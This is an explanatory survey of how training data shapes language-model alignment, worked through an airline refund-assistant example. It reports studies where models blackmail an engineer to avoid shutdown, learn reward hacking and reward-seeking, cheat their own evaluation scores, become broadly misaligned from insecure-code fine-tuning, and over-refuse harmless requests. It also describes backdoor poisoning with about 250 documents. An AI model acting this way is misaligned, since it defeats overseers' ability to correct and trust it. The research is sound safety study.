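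In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its pretraining text portrays AI. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant might behave the same way. The team pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

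They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The scenarios fell into two groups, and the team had written the synthetic documents around the situations in the first group but not the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

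| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover. The case that ordinary web text makes models misbehave is weaker, because the first model and the model with bad examples were both close to the 50 percent that random choice between two options would give.

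All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, and the ordinary model 34 percent. The model with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think that a model that has seen descriptions of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Their post-training data mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic content, and had little on deception or power-seeking, so post-training aimed at those behaviours might have narrowed the gap between the models.

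Filtering out the web's discussion of AI made little difference once the good examples had been added. Tice and colleagues point out that the documents they added often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. The model trained on filtered text without these documents had almost no examples, good or bad, of an AI in such a situation to copy.

The good examples lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49 to 45 percent. Adding them only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining lowered it to 47 percent and worked nearly as well. After post-training, that model chose the bad option 15.2 percent of the time, against 13.2 percent for the model with examples throughout. A company like the airline could hardly pretrain a model itself, since each of these runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time, but it might manage a short extra stage on an open model.

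It is less certain whether the effect would survive the fine-tuning that follows. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained larger models, up to 110 billion weights, on documents about dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes according to a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned the models on cases where following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. But when 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

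The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. When fine-tuning covered only five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had not been trained on the charter's text. On this evidence, an airline that added documents about scrupulous assistants would still need to check its fine-tuning examples for careless promises and demonstrate every rule it cared about.

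### Do large models need clean text?

Developers also filter for quality, keeping well-written pages and discarding spam and repetition. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough computing power such filtering does more harm than good. They compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. Small models did better on filtered text. Models with 330 million weights or more did best on the unfiltered sample when trained on it for long enough.

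The researchers next added junk text to the training data. Strings of random letters did little harm to large models, and documents with their words shuffled helped them. A shuffled page about France, for example, still has "Paris" somewhere near "capital". For the full archive, the researchers predict that training on unfiltered text will beat training on text passed through a standard filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

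False statements are different from noise. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the false claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France if the claim appears often enough in its training text. They found few such contradictions in Common Crawl, and they did not test documents planted by an attacker.

Mohri and colleagues' results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because they measured capability, mainly how well a model predicts ordinary web pages and educational text. By that standard, a model is better if it also predicts papers on dangerous viruses well. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their model to predict such papers poorly, and they removed under a tenth of their documents to achieve this, while the strictest quality filter in Mohri and colleagues' comparison discarded 98 percent of the text.

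If large models can learn from shuffled words, they may also learn a good deal from the 20 unwanted documents that a safety filter leaves in a million. Rathi and Radford's results suggest otherwise, since their filters became more effective as models grew. But their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and K2-Horizon's largest has about 200 times as many.

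## How do labelled examples turn a rule into behaviour?

A developer who can't filter out a habit can use labelled data to train the model to behave differently. The developer must first turn the airline's rule against promising or implying unlisted compensation into specific conversations with replies, and someone has to decide which replies break the rule.

### From the rule to a dataset

Some replies are easy to judge. "You'll get 10 percent back" breaks the rule when the policy lists no such refund, and "I can't refund this fare" does not. A reply like "I'll pass this to the refunds team, who usually help in cases like yours" is harder to judge, because one labeller might read it as an ordinary referral and another as an implied refund. The labellers' instructions therefore have to be more detailed than the rule. For example, labellers could be instructed to consider what a reasonable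 passenger would expect after reading the reply, then check that expectation against the policy.

Before paying for thousands of labels, the airline could have two people label the same 200 replies separately. The results here are invented:

| | Second labeller: good | Second labeller: bad |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: good | 170 | 8 |
| First labeller: bad | 10 | 12 |

The two agree on 182 replies, or 91 percent. But most of the replies are harmless, so two people who flagged replies at random, at the same rates, would still agree about 81 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

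κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.910 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 0.52

Perfect agreement would give 1, and chance agreement 0. Of the 30 replies that at least one person flagged, both flagged only 12.

It is more useful to have someone who knows the policy read the 18 disputed replies than to add a third labeller and take the majority view, which would settle every case without showing why people disagreed. Some disagreements will come from labelling mistakes and others from a gap in the instructions. When there is a gap, the airline has to decide what it wants, write the decision down and have the labellers redo similar cases.

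Labellers still disagree some of the time. According to Ji and colleagues, OpenAI hired 40 contractors in 2022 to create and label its preference data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the resulting InstructGPT models, reports that these labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. But they were comparing the overall quality of replies, and labellers applying a single narrow rule should agree more often.

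The dataset also needs examples close to the rule's boundary, on both sides. If every passenger with a cancelled flight in the training examples receives a certificate, the model may learn to offer one whenever a passenger mentions a cancellation. The airline can prevent this by including pairs of conversations in which a single difference, such as whether the passenger has gold membership, changes the correct reply.

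Finally, the airline keeps some examples out of training to use as a test. A random sample would contain near copies of the training conversations, and a model could pass by memorising them. The airline gets a better idea of how the assistant will handle requests nobody anticipated if it holds back a whole kind of situation, such as every conversation in which a passenger says another employee has already agreed to a refund.

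### What training does with the labels

In supervised fine-tuning, if x is the conversation so far and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the good reply, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; weights)

and training adjusts the weights to make it smaller. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the loss, while a token at 0.002 adds about 6.2, so training works hardest on the tokens that the model found unlikely. The sum leaves out the passenger's words, because the airline doesn't want to train its model to write complaints.

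This loss contains no bad replies. It raises the probability of a correct refusal in conversations like those in the dataset, but it never looks at the particular ways in which the model tends to give in. Preference training does. The model that learns to predict labellers' rankings is called a reward model, and it gives each reply a score r. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a labeller prefers the first reply:

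P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The loss for a labelled pair is −log σ(r_good − r_bad).

Suppose a passenger without insurance asks for 10 percent back. Reply A declines and explains the policy, reply B agrees "as an exception", and the labellers prefer A. Early in training, the reward model might score the friendlier B at 0.9 and A at 0.2. These scores give A a 33 percent chance of being the preferred reply, and the loss is 1.10. Later in training, the scores might be 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which raises A's chance to 88 percent and lowers the loss to 0.13.

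Labelling errors shrink the gap between the scores of A and B. If a tenth of the labels on such pairs wrongly favour B, the loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.9, which is a gap of about 2.2. If a quarter are wrong, the gap that minimises the loss falls to about 1.1. A smaller gap makes sense when people really do differ, for example about how apologetic a refusal should be. But when the rule is firm, careless labelling weakens the penalty for breaking it.

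Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant, π, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Without the second term, the assistant could drift towards strange replies that score well only because the reward model never saw anything like them. Ji and colleagues warn of this problem: a model can learn to maximise its feedback without producing replies that people want.

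If A and B were the only possible replies, the best solution would be

π(B) / π(A) = π₀(B) / π₀(A) × e^((r_B − r_A)/β)

Suppose the starting model makes the false promise 20 percent of the time, and A scores 2 points higher. The trained model makes the promise 3.3 percent of the time with β at 1, and about 0.5 percent with β at 0.5. The airline can lower the rate further, though never to zero, by reducing β, but that also leaves the assistant freer to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

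A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model. It trains the assistant on each pair with the loss

−log σ( β log [π(y_good) / π₀(y_good)] − β log [π(y_bad) / π₀(y_bad)] )

This loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so training can reduce it while making both replies less likely, as long as the bad one's probability falls faster. The probability then shifts to some other reply, which may be worse than either. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2024) describes a Llama model whose refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent during DPO training meant to make it refuse.

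### How many examples?

Early studies found that a small set of examples could change how a model answers. In the PALMS study, Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on just 80 question-and-answer texts about sensitive topics. Human raters judged the models' answers closer to the intended values, and the effect grew with model size. InstructGPT used far more data: about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

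Zhou and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that a thousand carefully chosen examples were enough. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on a set of that size, and human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of comparisons. In their tests, better answers and more varied questions improved the results, but more examples from the same source did not.

For refusals, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a few hundred safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones made small models much safer. Adding more safety examples led the models to refuse harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones.

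These results fit Lin and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning changes relatively few tokens, but they mostly concern average-case behaviour. More recent work on harder situations found that the number of correct examples mattered less than their content.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in invented workplace dilemmas. Each test gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved properly. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

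### Giving the reasons

The team then produced new transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt. The most effective version told the model to be open about its uncertainty, work within established rules, and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, which is a way of moving a prompt's effect into the weights. The assistant made the same choices as before, but its replies now more often explained why. Training on the new transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3 percent. Results were similar when every dataset contained 8,000 transcripts, so the improvement did not come from having more data.

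A more surprising dataset worked even better. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant never has to act. About 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate to around 1 percent, while the closely matched dilemmas took about 85 million tokens to do the same. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios closely matching the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trains a model on copies of a test can easily end up learning nothing from the test.

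The quality of the replies made a large difference. A model wrote each reply, then rewrote it after rereading the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of 1 percent. More varied training data also helped. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the team added descriptions of unneeded software tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary harmful requests. Behaviour in the workplace dilemmas then improved slightly faster.

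This is good evidence for including reasons, but it doesn't completely isolate their effect. An instruction that draws out explanations may also make replies more careful in other ways, and rewriting a reply could change anything in it. The main results come from one company's models and three kinds of invented dilemma. Still, one set of transcripts worked far better than the other, even though every transcript in both sets of about 10,000 showed the right action.

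In constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to a list of written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. The model also judges which of two replies better follows the principles, and these judgements replace many of the human preference labels. In deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, developers give a model the text of a safety policy and have it reason about how the policy applies before it answers. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the good examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy unaided.

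Anthropic's first constitution was a list of separate principles. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a long document that explains the reasons for most of its guidance. Anthropic uses Claude to turn this document into training conversations, replies and rankings of replies. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that they generally prefer judgement to rules because rules fail in cases nobody foresaw. They also worry that teaching a model to recommend professional help even when it doesn't serve the person may generalise in an unintended way, leading the model to see itself as mainly protecting itself. They keep firm rules for cases where mistakes are very serious, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation.

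Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one set of experiments. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed at harmlessness. The benefit might not last through training with an opposing aim, since 164 contrary examples undid most of the effect in Baines and colleagues' work with the shipping charter.

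OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI argues that models need to understand human values to handle situations that their instructions don't address. The new version drops much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It groups the rest under faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully follow the document and that it is exploring new ways to train them on it, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

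In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The airline's dataset would have the same flaw if it contained only blatant promises and flat refusals.

For refunds, the airline probably wants a firm rule and an explanation. Passengers will argue for exceptions, and a flexible assistant would reward them for arguing. But the training replies could also explain that the assistant has no authority to grant a refund, and that a passenger who relies on a false promise may lose money. None of these studies tested whether giving reasons helps with such a narrow commercial rule. Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly on the problem is sensible for some narrow failures.

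### Automating the work

Writing these examples takes time, and AI systems can now do much of it. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an automated agent that starts from a single example of a bad reply. It guesses what about the request caused the failure and proposes variations on that guess. For each variation, it writes 20 requests that should expose the problem and 20 harmless counterparts. To reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, it also wrote conversations in which the user was right to correct the assistant, because the model might otherwise have learned to reject valid corrections too.

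Ten rounds of this produced about 2,000 requests for each problem. The agent set aside the variations least like the others as a final test, then repeatedly fine-tuned the model with different settings and mixtures of data. It also added ordinary training examples so the model would keep its other abilities.

On the agent's final sycophancy test, a model with 7 billion weights gave in to the user's error 5.3 percent of the time after training, and wrongly resisted a valid correction 1.1 percent of the time. On a sycophancy test written by other researchers, training cut its failure rate from 68 to 42 percent. The much higher failure rate on the outside test suggests that the agent's own test was easier for the model it had trained. A second model, from the Llama family, lost other abilities so readily that the agent used 85 percent of the training data to preserve them, and its sycophancy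 fell by only a few points.

A3 chooses data and settings within a fixed procedure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents more freedom. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten problems for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about half an hour of training per attempt. They could see their scores on three to five safety tests but not the test questions. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

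For each test, the share of the safety gap closed is

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

so raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests for each problem with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one of them fails to improve.

| Problem | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
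| Deception | Says under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
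| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The top-ranked method for each problem also improved the score on a further test hidden from the agents, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best method against deception used closely matched pairs of training examples, like the airline's passengers with and without gold membership. The two examples in a pair were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict everything. Across all the methods, larger training sets did not lead to better scores.

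The study reports that the methods largely preserved general ability, but there is some reason to doubt this. Its check could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if training had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results were not fully independent, because several problems shared a model, but the training probably did make these models worse at following instructions. That would matter to an airline that puts its policy in the system prompt.

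The agents also outscored 28 human safety researchers. Anthropic highlights the result for deception, where the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20 percent. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' score. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Cost may be the more important difference, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher cost $150.

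In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had produced a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. By comparison, Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about 300,000 preference pairs. However, the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training, so the result was not due to the 2,400 examples alone. Sonnet was also trying to raise Opus's score on the same automated audit that produced the final figure, whereas the audit had been a separate check in the experiments on small models. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

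An agent that optimises a score may also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance, and in some it tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method.

Optimisation can push a model too far towards refusal even when it involves no cheating. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had an OpenAI model repair a version of Google's Gemma 4 from which someone had removed most refusals. In 12 hours it wrote a training set of 1,098 conversations. The damaged model had given harmful help in 470 of 663 graded answers, compared with 26 for Google's original and one for the repaired model. But the repaired model also refused in 25 of 348 answers to harmless requests, up from none before the repair and compared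 with 8 for the original. Skye and Eam had set a limit of five percentage points on that increase. The repaired model met the limit on the questions that the OpenAI model could test repeatedly, but exceeded it on the questions they had held back.

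## How can training data teach behaviour nobody intended?

Skye and Eam wanted Gemma to refuse harmful requests, but their training set also taught it to refuse some harmless ones. This can happen with any set of examples, because several rules can produce the same replies. Suppose every passenger who argues in the airline's training conversations is asking for something the policy forbids. At least three rules would then fit the data equally well.

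| What the model might learn | Training conversations | Gold member with a valid claim, who argues | Passenger with no valid claim, when the model expects no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the policy | Declines | Offers the certificate | Declines |
| Decline whenever a passenger argues | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Do what the reviewer would mark as good | Declines | Offers the certificate | Could do anything |

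Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how training chooses between two such rules, A and B:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(data | A) / P(data | B) × P(A) / P(B)

If both rules fit the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1. The outcome then depends on P(A) / P(B), which compares how readily the model would have adopted each rule before it saw the examples. Pretraining largely determines this ratio, and developers cannot measure it directly.

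This problem is older than language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for, and a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

The airline can rule out "decline whenever a passenger argues" by adding conversations with eligible passengers who argue. It is much harder to rule out "do what the reviewer would mark as good", because the reviewer marks the added conversations too.

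### Insecure code

The best-known example comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. The team then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people or harmful to the user. It wrote, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6 percent of the time.

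Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. The model trained on secure code behaved normally. The other dataset kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class, and the model trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models, so its size depends on the model as well as the data.

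The educational control matters most, because the assistant wrote the same kind of code in both datasets. The difference is whether the assistant harms a trusting user by hiding a flaw in their program or helps a user by supplying an example for a class. One explanation is the persona selection model, which Engels and Nanda (2026) discuss in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* On this account, training selects the sort of assistant that would have written the examples. Pretraining data contains many descriptions of malicious characters, and such a character would both sabotage code and express contempt for people.

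OpenAI researchers found some support for this inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity that was associated with morally bad characters in ordinary text and became stronger in the misaligned models. When they artificially strengthened this pattern, misaligned answers became more common, and when they weakened it, such answers became less common. They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

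*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. Some erosion is plausible, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. But erosion alone doesn't explain why training on the same flawed code had so little effect when the user had asked for it. Betley and colleagues also found that their model still refused many harmful requests, unlike a model fine-tuned to comply with them.

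*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the same effect without code, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, with up to 40 percent of answers misaligned. If the airline's training data included a batch of replies that quietly cheated passengers, the assistant could therefore learn to misbehave in other ways too. A search for hostile or offensive language would find nothing in the replies or the code, but someone who knew the airline's policy could find the bad replies, just as a security expert could have found the flaws in the code.

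The datasets behind these results consisted largely or entirely of harmful answers, and most of the GPT-4o model's replies to unrelated questions were still acceptable. The results therefore do not mean that every careless example corrupts a model.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The educational control suggests a remedy for data that a developer can't fully clean. In inoculation prompting, the developer fine-tunes the model on training examples with an added instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before the model is used.

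Suppose the airline wants to train its assistant on old call-centre transcripts because the staff were friendly and clear. In some transcripts, the staff also promised refunds that the policy didn't allow. For each token in a training reply, supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score that the model converts into a probability, with a force proportional to

1 − P(token | text so far)

In an invented example, if the model gives the start of a false promise a probability of 0.02, the force is 0.98. Adding "You often bend the refund rules" to the system prompt might raise the probability to 0.8, which reduces the force to 0.2. Because the instruction already makes the false promise likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. The instruction doesn't make the friendly tone any more likely, so the model still learns it.

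Two teams published this method in October 2025, both calling it inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a system prompt describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant. When tested without that prompt, or with one asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model showed no emergent misalignment.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) tested whether a model could learn one trait from its training without learning another. The team used half of a set of 3,372 instructions for training and the other half for evaluation. In one test, the training favoured replies that were both playful and brief, but the team wanted the model to learn only the playfulness. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts, and hardly any briefer. The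 more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the better it usually worked. But an instruction could be too strong. One drew out more of a trait than the training favoured, and the model was predicted to end up with less of the trait than it had at the start.

The method has also worked in reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat. Learning to cheat made it misaligned in other situations. When the researchers stated in the prompt that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated almost every time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

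However, a model can still produce the unwanted behaviour after inoculation. Tan and colleagues easily brought back the misaligned answers with the system prompt "You are evil". The prompts "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also brought them back to some degree. An ordinary instruction may therefore trigger the behaviour if it resembles the training context. The airline's assistant might behave well until its system prompt mentioned exceptions to the refund rules, which a real policy could easily include. Removing the bad transcripts would be safer where the airline can find them.

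### Traits carried by unrelated data

Training data can sometimes teach unintended behaviour even when a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model only on these numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

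The trait can affect more than a one-word answer. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student of a cat-loving teacher replied, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with sinister associations from a misaligned teacher's output, and the student still gave misaligned answers to some questions.

The effect largely depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified version of the result, and the argument for a squared-error loss is short. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J describe how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. One small training step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The movement in the teacher's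 direction is proportional to

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any inputs, even number sequences, moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is. If the two models start from different weights, the argument fails, and in the experiments the effect mostly disappeared.

Later work suggests the effect is less uniform. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a neighbouring trait instead of the teacher's own. In an experiment with teachers that preferred different shades of red, the vermilion teacher's students gained more preference for red and scarlet than for vermilion.

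Engels and Nanda, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, studied three unwanted traits in a version of Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in an artificial test. Filtering out examples of these traits often worked surprisingly badly. Date confusion and blackmail came mostly from the model that had written the replies in the training data. The researchers found small sets of prompts for which replacing the replies with a different model's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. Perhaps the remaining examples still carried the trait, and the replacement replies counteracted it.

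Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the data were responsible. They considered seven explanations, including subliminal learning and the possibility that very mild examples of a trait could slip past a filter. Even so, an airline that has a model write its training replies should test that model's behaviour as well as read the replies. It should then test the assistant for traits that none of the examples seem to contain.

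### About 250 documents

An outsider can also deliberately add harmful examples to the data, which is called data poisoning. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text, so larger datasets seemed to offer protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

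Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach models of every size they tested to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The largest models needed no more than this, although they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

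Spot checks offer little protection at these proportions. If 250 documents in a corpus of 100 million are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 2.5 percent chance of containing one. Reviewers would need to read about 1.2 million documents for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Automated filters can scan every document, but they need some way to recognise the poisoned ones. Knowing where each document came from also helps, particularly for fine-tuning data, where the airline can limit who contributes.

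The main experiments used a simple, harmless behaviour, so they don't show that 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated. The study also didn't test models as large as K2-Horizon, which has about 29 times as many weights as the study's largest model. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the corpus and past its filters.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn unintended behaviour from the way it is scored. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend, as when a program in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on that reasoning. A reward-seeking model can still behave correctly, for example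 if it considers cheating on a test but solves the problem properly because it decides the grader would probably notice.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards only what the developer wants, because a reward-seeker then behaves the same as a model that shares the developer's aims. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and reports. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were swapped. The researchers didn't put these claims in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

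They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
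| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Later versions of the model might simply learn more from any document they read. To check this, the team used similar documents about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. When the conflict was between two other parties, the results changed comparatively little. The growing effect therefore seems specific to graders.

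The size of the effect is less certain. On the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its previous level, probably because both mentioned honesty so often. OpenAI explains that the method compares two sets because one alone could not reveal reward-seeking. The method also gave a sensible result on a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader was 86 points for that version and 33 points for the original.

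In an independent test, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and found no increase in reward-seeking. The test was one person's course project on a different model, and Olmo's training was probably much smaller than o3's, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

### Why a trait spreads

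The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a simple formula for how a behaviour spreads in reinforcement learning. If it appears in a share π of the model's attempts, and those attempts score Ā above the average for the same task, then each batch of training increases its weight by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

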